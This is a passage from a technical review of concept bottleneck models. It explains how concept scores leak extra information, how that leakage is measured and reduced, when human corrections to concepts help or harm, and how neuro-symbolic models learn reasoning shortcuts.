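Early research blamed joint training, in which the label error also adjusts the extractor. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that scores also leak under sequential training, in which the extractor is trained without the label. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values can't help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

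The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The scores therefore preserve part of the layout of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone predicts with 86% accuracy whether the digit is odd or even. Leakage also occurred with meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries through the space of images. Soft scores were again more useful than the true values, and the gap grew with the number of concepts.

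Concept scores can even carry information that is irrelevant to the task. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room, with the object's shape as the label. The scene's orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the label. The CBM's scores removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, over and above what the true concepts revealed, compared with 43% for the internal activations of an ordinary network. The concept penalty reduced this extra information, but nothing in the training objective required the extractor to discard the rest.

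Joint training further encourages leakage. The usual concept penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true value. In the tanager example, scoring a perched bird at 0.8 instead of 0.9, or a flying bird at 0.2 instead of 0.1, raises the penalty by 0.12. This happens for half the photographs, so the average penalty rises by 0.06. Leaking can reduce the label error from 0.69, the value for guessing between two species, to almost zero. It therefore gives a lower total error than always outputting 0.9 or 0.1, unless λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is above about 12.

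The incentive is strongest when the concept set is incomplete, because then the label error can't fall far without extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues built a case where they could calculate that limit. Each example had three independent hidden numbers, the concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They left the third concept out of the model. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The true values of the two remaining concepts allow an AUC of 0.875, but a jointly trained CBM reached 0.999.

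Each of the other two scores carried information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit to the model did not help. The unit did not consistently learn the missing concept, and sometimes it carried information about the other two instead. Leakage occurred even in a model with all three concepts, where each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6.

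In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing concepts on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They used the oracle impurity score, which compares how strongly the concept scores predict one another with how strongly the true values do. For a jointly trained CBM with soft scores, the impurity was 4.7 with the full concept list, 13.0 when they removed a random half of the concepts, and 16.3 when they instead removed the half that best predicted the species.

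How much can leak also depends on how many numbers represent each concept. A concept embedding model often uses a vector of 16 numbers per concept. In the test with the coloured objects, these vectors removed 41% of the uncertainty about the orientation, about twice as much as the CBM's scores and nearly as much as the ordinary network. On CUB, however, Almudévar and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two designs.

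Leakage differs from a side channel, which carries unnamed features separately from the concept scores. In a model with a side channel, the concept scores need not leak, and they may leak less because the label no longer depends on them alone. The user can also see that the channel exists and test how much the model depends on it.

### Measuring it

To estimate task leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concept values, and the other from the true values and the scores. For each classifier, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label on new data estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the second average from the first estimates the leakage. They tested the method on artificial scores containing varying amounts of extra information. The estimates mostly rose and fell with that amount,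 and boosted decision trees gave the most reliable ones. Some estimates were negative, although an amount of information cannot be, so small values are hard to trust. A weak classifier can also miss a leak. In the tanager example, a classifier that only multiplies the score by a weight would find only part of the bit.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores that look at one concept or one pair at a time. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) takes each concept in turn, measures what its predicted score reveals about the label, subtracts what its true value reveals, and averages the differences. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for every pair of concepts, with the second concept in place of the label. Apart from any rescaling, they compare

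I(Ĉᵢ; Y) with I(Cᵢ; Y), and I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) with I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Estimating these quantities requires examples with known labels and true concept values. For terms that use only true values, counting how often each combination occurs is enough. Terms that use the predicted scores need an approximation, such as sorting the scores into bins, because the scores are continuous. Each term involves only two variables, so it is far easier to estimate than a quantity that involves all 112 CUB concepts at once.

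Pairwise measures such as CTL and ICL miss some leaks. For example, two concepts' scores might each vary slightly at random, with the label depending on whether the two variations match. Neither score alone carries any information about the label or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but the two scores together reveal the label. Misclassification can also hide leakage. The difference I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) equals the leaked information minus the information about Y that the true concept value would add to the score. If a score loses half a bit about the species through misclassification and gains half a bit through leakage, the difference is zero and the leakage goes undetected.

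Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL are strong predictors of how models behave when someone corrects their concepts, better than earlier measures. This makes sense because a correction replaces the whole score, including any other information it carried. If a user of the tanager model confirms for every photograph whether the bird is perched, the scores become 1 or 0, and species accuracy falls from 100% to 50% although no concept was wrong. With inter-concept leakage, correcting the wing score can also delete information about the tail.

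A simpler measure compares accuracies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The paper uses FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, with eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts and pullovers, for example, are both tops, so the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. A CBM reached 91.2%, so its leakage was about 31 percentage points.

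A large surplus is clear evidence of leakage if the model has no side channel, which can raise accuracy legitimately. A surplus of zero does little to rule out leakage. On CUB with voted labels, the true concepts identify every species, so no model can have a surplus. That includes Park and colleagues' model, which still classified half of the birds correctly after training with 40% of its concept labels wrong.

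Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" in a different sense, to describe decisions supported by irrelevant information. They measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the output. A score that measures exactly the concept it is named after could still count as leakage in this sense if that concept is irrelevant to the label.

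### A model that scores near zero for the wrong reason

CTL and ICL describe what the concept scores contain, but not whether the label depends on them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) gives a case where this makes the scores misleading. Its benchmark contains cartoon robots of two types, and a known rule links the type to body parts such as the head and feet. The training images showed only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images, and the concept list covered only those six.

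They compared four designs: a plain CBM, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM that represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based model. They also rounded each model's concept predictions to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model judges to be present, so if accuracy falls, the model was using information that the rounding removed. The table gives the two leakage scores, from one training run, and the average change in accuracy on the robots whose concept predictions were rounded.

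| Design | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage as measured by CTL and ICL. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concept scores would not help it. A user who read those scores as the reasons for the label would be badly misled. The replacement test detects this problem because an intervention makes the model predict from the concepts, and its accuracy drops.

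Almudévar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of model because they measure its internal representation of the image. On the coloured objects, that representation removed 46% of the uncertainty about the orientation, slightly more than an ordinary network's did.

The plain CBM shows the reverse. Its scores carry some extra information, but its inference layer learned from true concept values and loses nothing when rounding removes that information. The embedding model is a mixture of both. Skirzyński and colleagues could recover from its vectors whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed or flat with at least 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of this. A leakage score is therefore best read together with a test of what the inference layer uses.

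### Passing on only yes or no

The most direct remedy is to round the scores before the inference layer receives them. Havasi and colleagues call models that do this hard CBMs, as opposed to soft CBMs, which pass on the unrounded scores. In the tanager example, the inference layer would receive only 1 or 0, and its accuracy would drop to 50%, the most that the concept alone allows.

If every concept prediction is right, the rounded scores equal the true values and can't leak, but they can still leak through mistakes. A CBM on CUB makes about four mistakes per photograph, and which concepts it gets wrong may depend on the species. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that a modest number of yes-or-no answers can capture a surprising amount about the data, even when the questions are meaningless.

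Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep soft scores while preventing leakage. Their method uses Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and measures confidence by the spread of the results.

Hard models usually predict labels less accurately than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete concept list and to an extractor that predicts each concept separately. Such an extractor can assign a substantial probability to both "fur" and "scales", although no animal in the data has both. Only a soft model can learn to interpret such combinations.

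They address the second problem by predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. They address the first by adding a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. A user who wants an explanation in named concepts only can average the channel out, with some loss of accuracy. The channel also provides an estimate of how complete the list of named concepts is, which is the ratio of the information those concepts carry about the label to the information they and the input together carry about it.

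Kalampalikis and colleagues tested the one-after-another design without a side channel. On the clothing images with eight concepts, it reached 52.3% accuracy, against 91.2% for the soft CBM. When they completed the concept list by adding three concepts about seasons, the two models reached 90.7% and 92.0%. On CUB, they reached 67.0% and 73.8%. So rounding lowers accuracy most where the soft model relied most on leakage.

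Their own remedy keeps the scores soft but restricts which classes each score can influence. The developer specifies the allowed connections in a graph, and the network has no others. Any information about T-shirts in the "shoes" score then can't affect whether the model outputs "T-shirt". On the clothing images, the surplus fell to zero, but accuracy fell to about 57%. Adding a side channel brought accuracy back to 92.4%. To stop the model from relying on the channel too much, they switch it off at random during training.

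### Penalties on extra information

Another approach changes the training objective to penalize extra information. These methods build on the information bottleneck, an idea from 2000 for learning a representation that keeps what is useful for predicting a target and discards the rest of the input.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that concept scores carry about the photograph and reward what they carry about the label. Leaked information about the label therefore incurs both the penalty and the reward. In the tanager example, leaking raises the information about the photograph from one bit to two, and about the species from zero to one. Their experiments weight the penalty at 0.5, so the leak would add half a bit to the penalty and one bit to the reward.

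The method did help by their own measures. On CUB, it raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut its impurity from 4.7 to 2.0. But impurity concerns how concepts predict one another, so the drop doesn't show that less information about the species leaked. It is also unclear why the method helped. Plain CBMs sometimes carried less information about the photograph than the penalised ones, the reverse of what the penalty should do. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain CBMs compress too indiscriminately and throw away useful information along with the rest.

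Almudévar and colleagues use a narrower penalty, on the information that a score carries about the photograph beyond its own concept, I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ). They give each concept two target values for the logit, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the squared distance from the target. All perched birds should then get the same score, whatever their species. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which blurs small differences. The tanager scores of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 1.4, and with that much noise one could tell them apart only about 66% of the time. The targets also simplify interventions, because they provide the values to set the scores to.

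On the generated images, even a light penalty removed all the irrelevant information. The penalty was less effective on photographs. With the strongest penalty on CUB, the scores removed 2.4% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list, down from 3.8%. Species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the share of uncertainty removed fell only slightly, from 18.5% to 17.6%.

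The loss of accuracy from reducing leakage is clearest on a set of robot-arm images where the label is an object's shape and the listed concepts have little to do with shape. A plain CBM identified the shape 99.9% of the time. As Almudévar and colleagues strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell to 92.7%, then 46.0%, then 24.9%. The hard model that predicts concepts one after another, which deals with leakage in an entirely different way, got 24.2%. The close match suggests that the named concepts support an accuracy of only about 25%, and that the plain CBM got the rest from leakage.

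## Whether leakage can be harmless, tested by correcting concepts

Most remedies for leakage reduce accuracy, and on the robot-arm images a strict bottleneck reduced it by about three quarters. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from results like these that some leakage should stay, as long as people can still correct the model's concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" broadly, to mean information in a side channel as well as extra information inside the concept scores.

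### The case for leaving some leakage in

The argument starts from the premise that real concept lists are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga says that having a large pretrained model write the list does not solve this, because CBMs built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A specialised task may also depend on properties that nobody can put into words, or that no existing model can recognise.

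The next premise is that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of CUB's 28 groups of concepts (wing colour is one group), leaving 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified the right species in only 47.6% of photographs. User studies suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability, so few would use such a model.

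The missing concepts explain only part of this loss. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a linear classifier the true values of 22 CUB concepts, and it classified 84.9% of the birds correctly. A hard CBM, which had to predict those concepts, reached 47.9%. The short list therefore accounts for about 15 points of the loss, and wrong concept predictions for another 37. A short list also leaves fewer concepts to offset a mistaken one, and the same design reached 69.6% with all 112. Much of what leakage adds on this benchmark may therefore compensate for the extractor's errors on features such as wings and beaks. The case for leakage is clearer on AwA2 with nine concepts, where the true values gave 76.2% and a concept embedding model reached 91.9%. That model almost certainly used information from outside the list.

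A model that can leak information does not always benefit from doing so. In the cartoon-robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, three designs could have leaked information about a foot shape that was missing from the concept list. Even after perfect corrections to the listed concepts, none of the three outperformed an ordinary network.

The last premise is that leakage need not spoil corrections if it stays separate from the named concepts. In the model with perched tanagers, correcting the concept score deleted the leaked bit because the same number encoded both the concept and the bit. In a model with a side channel, a correction changes the concept score but not the channel. This may explain why researchers disagree about concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues, whose leakage scores predict how models respond to corrections, found substantial leakage in concept embedding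 models at every setting. Yet in Espinosa Zarlenga's tests, these models responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained CBM, or better. Correcting a concept in these models replaces one vector with another that still carries leaked information.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. To illustrate them, suppose a collection has equal numbers of four kinds of bird, one for each combination of wing color (black or red) and crest (present or absent). Identifying a bird's kind takes two bits, one for the wing and one for the crest. The model's only named concept is "black wing".

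The conditions divide the representation of each concept into a part that a correction replaces, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ, that it leaves alone. R stands for all the residuals together. Sufficiency is the condition

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Someone who knows the true concept values must be able to learn as much about the label from the residual as from the whole photograph. In the example, the residual has to contain the bit about the crest.

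Localisation is the condition

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where −i means "all concepts except this one". The left side is what the correctable part adds about the label for someone who already has the residual and the model's other concepts. It should match what the true concept adds to the other true concepts. In the example, the wing score has to add one bit. If the residual also carried the wing colour, the score would add nothing, and the inference layer could ignore any correction to it.

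To get leakage of this kind, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label error after replacing every concept with its true value. This is the endpoint objective. Minimising it maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections leave the residual alone and the inference layer is flexible enough. The lowest error that the inference layer can then reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

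H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the error only by putting more information about the label into the residual.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation is that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, and that reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network without any concept penalty, picked 22 of its units, and overwrote them with true concept values for the endpoint objective. The units came to predict the concepts assigned to them with an average AUC of 0.81, which is well above chance, though a model trained on the concepts directly reached 0.94.

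### A leaky model compared with a strict one

The main test uses a hybrid CBM, which passes 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed units to a linear inference layer. Trained with the endpoint objective, it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. Its concept predictions were about as good, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the independent CBM's five. Two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, which is not significantly different. A hybrid trained without the endpoint objective shared only 2.01. Chance cannot explain the agreement, since the hybrid could have given its largest weights to any of 522 inputs.

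Corrections also improved the hybrid's accuracy, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the endpoint objective, corrections barely helped a hybrid of this size. They were also less useful where they overwrote leaked information. On AwA2 with nine concepts, the first corrections lowered the accuracy of jointly trained soft CBMs, even with the endpoint objective.

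Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent CBM does. One reason is that the five largest weights don't show how much the other inputs contribute. If five concepts each added 2 to a species' sum and 500 unnamed units each added 0.1, the concepts would contribute 10 and the unnamed units 50. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units did affect the labels. If the hybrid's concept scores support accuracy no higher than the independent CBM's 47.6%, removing the side channel would change the label of at least a quarter of the photographs. For those photographs, the table of concept contributions leaves out something that decided the label.

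Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. But although the strict model's 22 concepts may not cover everything that makes a bird a scarlet tanager, anyone can recompute the model's label from its concept scores and weights. Recomputing the hybrid's label also requires the values of 500 unnamed units.

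### A correction that makes the output worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examined whether the two conditions guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = L(S) − L(∅),

where L(S) is the average label error after the correction and L(∅) the average without any. The residual stays fixed. If η(S) is positive, correct information has made the model worse on average.

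They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Their construction works with the four kinds of bird if the label is a number. In this example, a black wing adds 1 to the label and a crest adds 3, so a bird with both has the label 4. The extractor gets the wing wrong in 10% of photographs.

The side channel does not record the crest directly. It records whether the crest matches the wing score, with 0 if both are present or both absent, and 1 otherwise. The inference layer works out the crest by combining the two, much as one decodes a message with a key. Take a bird with a red wing and a crest, whose correct label is 3, and suppose the extractor has scored the wing as black:

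| | Wing score | Side channel | Inferred crest | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0 | present | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0 | absent | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9 |

The side channel encoded the crest using the wrong wing score as the key. When the user corrects that score, the key changes but the encoded message does not, so the model now gets the crest wrong. This happens for every bird with a misjudged wing and for no others. The average squared error therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

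Localisation holds because the side channel is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the wing score, so the score adds a full bit about the label. Sufficiency fails only to the extent that the extractor makes mistakes, because the side channel and the true wing colour together reveal the crest except where the extractor was wrong about the wing. The shortfall is 0.47 bits at an error rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. If the error rate is 1% and the crest adds 100 instead of 3, the conditions hold more closely, but the harm rises from 0.8 to about 100.

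The "arbitrarily large" harm depends heavily on this choice of scale. If the value of the crest is fixed, the harm shrinks to zero as the extractor improves. The output is also wrong for the same 10% of birds before and after the correction, and only the size of the errors changes. Verghese and colleagues show that even the inference layer with the lowest possible error on uncorrected inputs causes this harm, so a bad inference layer does not explain it.

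The theorem partly agrees with Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper, which already said that no property of the concept representations alone can make a model correctable, because the inference layer also has to use them properly. The paper proposed the endpoint objective to make the layer do so. That objective would help in the bird example, since it penalises errors made after the wing is given its true value. With many concepts, however, it penalises errors only when all of them are correct.

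### Harm on the way to a full correction

Someone using a model with 112 concepts will probably check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic objective to training. It draws a random set of concepts that are already corrected and one more to correct, and penalises any increase in the label error caused by the extra correction:

max(0, L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S)).

If no single correction raises the error, no sequence of corrections can be harmful. The penalty can change the side channel and the inference layer but not the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

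They first tried this on simulated data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen that the model never saw. With so few named concepts, they could test all 32 combinations of corrections in all 120 possible orders. Without either objective, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The more the label depended on the unseen concepts, the more orders were harmful. The endpoint objective removed the harm that remained after all five corrections, but not the harm after only some of them. Adding the monotonic objective cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%.

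The CUB experiment used 80 lists of 50 concepts, with three hybrid models trained on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With neither objective, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With the endpoint objective, the same corrections lowered the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic objective reduced that share to 51.4% and the worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three cases.

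These harms are frequent but very small. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so an increase of 0.0054 means this probability typically falls by about 0.5% of its value. The count of harmful orders includes any increase above one hundred-millionth. But each figure is an average over the whole test set, so a correction that helps most photographs a little may still badly mislead the model about one.

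Some of the harm may also come from annotation errors rather than leakage. Verghese and colleagues used CUB's inconsistent original annotations as the true values, so some of the "corrections" were probably wrong.

The corrections also helped very little. With the endpoint objective, supplying all 50 concept values raised the typical probability of the right species by only about 0.2%. Either gains and losses cancelled out, or the models depended little on their named concepts. A model that ignored those concepts completely would show no harm on any path and would satisfy the monotonic objective perfectly.

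### When the side channel is out of step

Verghese and colleagues attribute much of the harm to combinations that were absent from the inference layer's training, such as a corrected wing score paired with a side channel produced alongside the wrong score. Marcou and colleagues try to keep the side channel consistent with corrected concepts. For each photograph, their model predicts a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the concept scores and 20 unnamed variables, including how strongly each varies with the others. When a user corrects a concept, the model shifts every variable linked to it. In the four-kinds example, correcting the wing could also flip the side channel, and the model would still get the crest right.

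On CUB with 22 concepts, this model, trained with the endpoint objective, reached 68.2% accuracy before any corrections and more than 90% after all of them. Without that objective, corrections still helped, but less. In a version with 500 unnamed variables, corrections hardly changed accuracy without the objective. These results average over random corrections, so we cannot tell from them how many correction orders pass through a harmful state. Marcou and colleagues note that the learned links may be too weak to shift the unnamed variables much.

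A side channel can go wrong in another way when the photographs differ from those in training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. A plain CBM became as accurate as on clean photographs, because the corrections had replaced all of its inference layer's input. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate than on clean ones, because its vectors still carried information distorted by the noise. Their remedy reduces the leaked part of a concept's vector when the model's prediction of that concept is uncertain. Without a safeguard like this, corrections work worst on unusual inputs, where a person's help is probably most needed.

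### Correcting a model and knowing why it decided

Most of these experiments measure whether a model is accurate or whether corrections improve it. Someone who reads the concept scores can't learn from either measure why the model chose its label. The endpoint-trained hybrid does well on both, but its extra 26 points of accuracy almost certainly come from units that cannot be named in its explanations, which suggests that the explanations are incomplete.

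The theorem of Verghese and colleagues also bears on explanations. In the bird example, the output is the wing score plus three times the inferred crest, so an explanation would attribute 1 to the black wing. But changing the wing score moved the output from 4 to 0, because the score also affects how the model infers the crest. The explanation therefore misstates the wing score's effect, even though both conditions for benign leakage nearly hold. The small harms on CUB are weaker evidence about explanations, because a model can avoid harm by hardly using its concepts.

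*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests faithfulness by correcting concepts, because a model that relies on what its concepts mean should improve when given their true values. A model that gets worse fails the test, although noisy concept labels can also cause a failure. A pass is less informative, because the hybrid passes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds the reverse test, which supplies false concept values and checks whether accuracy drops. It calls the result responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. Both tests can show that the label depends on the concepts, but neither can show that it depends only on them.

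Finding out what a side channel contributes requires changing it. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the channel's contents with something that does not depend on the input, and count how often the label stays the same. They point out that a model may respond very well to corrections and still have much of the relevant information in its side channel. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves. An incomplete list of concepts therefore cannot be the only reason models use side channels.

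Another reason is that the inference layer may be too simple. If a label applies when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can produce it. A linear model can still get the label right by computing the combination in its side channel, where the user cannot see it.

Debot and Marra then penalised models during training whenever removing the side channel would change their predictions. On photographs of celebrities, where the models predicted three labels, the most accurate linear model without the penalty reached 84.94% accuracy. For the label "young", many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units. With the penalty, overall accuracy was 84.75%, and the large weights for "young" moved to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit sums, however, linear models were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, and were usually wrong otherwise.

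## Concepts that track something other than their name

A self-driving car stops for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, but its explanation cites a red light. The decision is right, as it will be in every similar scene, because the car's rule is to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts the right labels using concepts that don't match their names.

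The car in the example uses a neuro-symbolic model. It has the same two parts as a CBM, but people write the inference layer as a logical rule. Training usually fits the extractor to the task labels alone, because nobody has annotated the concepts. Suppose the extractor gives a scene 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and the car stops if either is present. If the model treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the scores gives the same probability, so training on "stop" and "go" labels doesn't favor either set of scores.

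### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Two concepts give four possible road situations. A concept map lists what the model reports in each. The table shows the intended map and two others.

| True situation | Intended map | Merged map | Swapped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | clear road | clear road | clear road |
| red light only | red light only | red light only | pedestrian only |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only |
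| both | both | red light only | both |

All three maps give the right label in every row. The car may go only if the road is clear, so the model must classify a clear road as clear. The other three situations all lead to "stop", so the model can classify each of them as any of the three without changing the label. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that give the right label in every row, of which 26 misclassify at least one situation.

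More data of the same kind leaves the count at 27, because the training set already contains all four situations and another million photographs would only repeat them with the same labels. If no photograph showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the model could output any combination of concept values for that situation, and the count would rise to 36. In general, when the training set contains every combination, a label shared by *M* of them multiplies the count by *M* to the power *M*. Adding a stop sign as a third reason to stop means that seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 maps.

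Only nine of the 27 maps correctly identify a lone pedestrian. Some wrong maps still produce correct explanations part of the time. When the light is red and nobody is in the road, the merged map correctly outputs a red light, but it would have given the same output for a pedestrian. The explanation is correct but not faithful, like the one from the bird model that recognised black wings by the oak leaves.

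The decisions go wrong once the rule changes. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the car's extractor in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people. If the extractor reports a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 maps, 15 cause the ambulance to drive on in at least one of the two situations with a pedestrian. Formal verification would not catch the problem either. An engineer can prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is present, but that concept is a number inside the model and may not correspond to a pedestrian on the road.

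The count does not measure how likely a shortcut is, since training doesn't pick a map at random. To measure that, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on two small tasks whose training data included every combination of concept values. For each kind and task, they kept 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. In one task, the models had to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of ones. They received the bits themselves as input, so there was nothing to misperceive, but all 90 learned a shortcut. In the other task, adding two handwritten digits, 83%, 97% or 100% of the models learned one, depending on the kind of model.

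### When labels are enough to identify the concepts

The formal theory describes an extractor by its concept map α. For each combination *g* of true concept values, α(*g*) is the extractor's average output over all inputs with those values. The intended map is the identity, α(*g*) = *g*. With β as the inference layer, α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, if the network is able to learn it, and if

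β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

A map is deterministic if it always outputs a single combination with certainty. The counting theorem gives the number of deterministic shortcuts as the number of learnable deterministic maps that satisfy this equation, minus one for the identity. The theorem assumes that the input determines the true concept values and that these determine the label. The count depends on the rule, which combinations occur in the data, which maps the architecture can express, and anything the training objective requires beyond correct labels.

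An extractor can also split its probability between combinations of concepts. If it responds to a lone pedestrian by putting half its probability on "red light only" and half on "pedestrian only", the car still always stops. Two deterministic solutions can be mixed in infinitely many proportions, so the mixtures cannot be counted. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that they don't need to be counted if the inference layer has a property called extremality, which means that spreading probability over combinations with different labels never makes the model more certain of a label than putting it all on one combination would. With such a layer, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no others, and every model that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the right concepts.

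A rule that gives each combination of concepts its own label brings the number of shortcuts to zero, but few real tasks have one. Restricting the extractor can also do this. Suppose the same network reads each of two handwritten digits separately, and the label is their sum. A pair of fours has the label 8, so the network has to read a four as 4, and the same argument works for every other digit. With this restriction, the share of shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks in the experiments by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues.

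The restriction would not have worked with two bits instead of three. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the parity of two bits right, whereas flipping three bits changes the parity. The restriction is also hard to apply to the car. If one network received only the traffic lights and another only the people, the identity would be the only map left. But a detector has to find the lights and the people in the picture first, and it makes its own mistakes.

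Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a task has any shortcut is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as showing that a logical formula has no solution. They also construct a task where no swap of two concept values preserves the labels but a longer cycle of values does, so testing swaps alone is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

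### Models that learn the rule as well

In most CBMs the inference layer is also learned, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the theory to this case, assuming at first that there are no concept labels. The learned concepts then have no names until a person interprets them, so a difference in naming alone should not count as a fault. They say a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept equals one true concept, apart from the order of the concepts and a reversible relabelling of their values, and if the inference layer undoes these changes before applying the right rule. A model that fits the task labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics has a joint reasoning shortcut.

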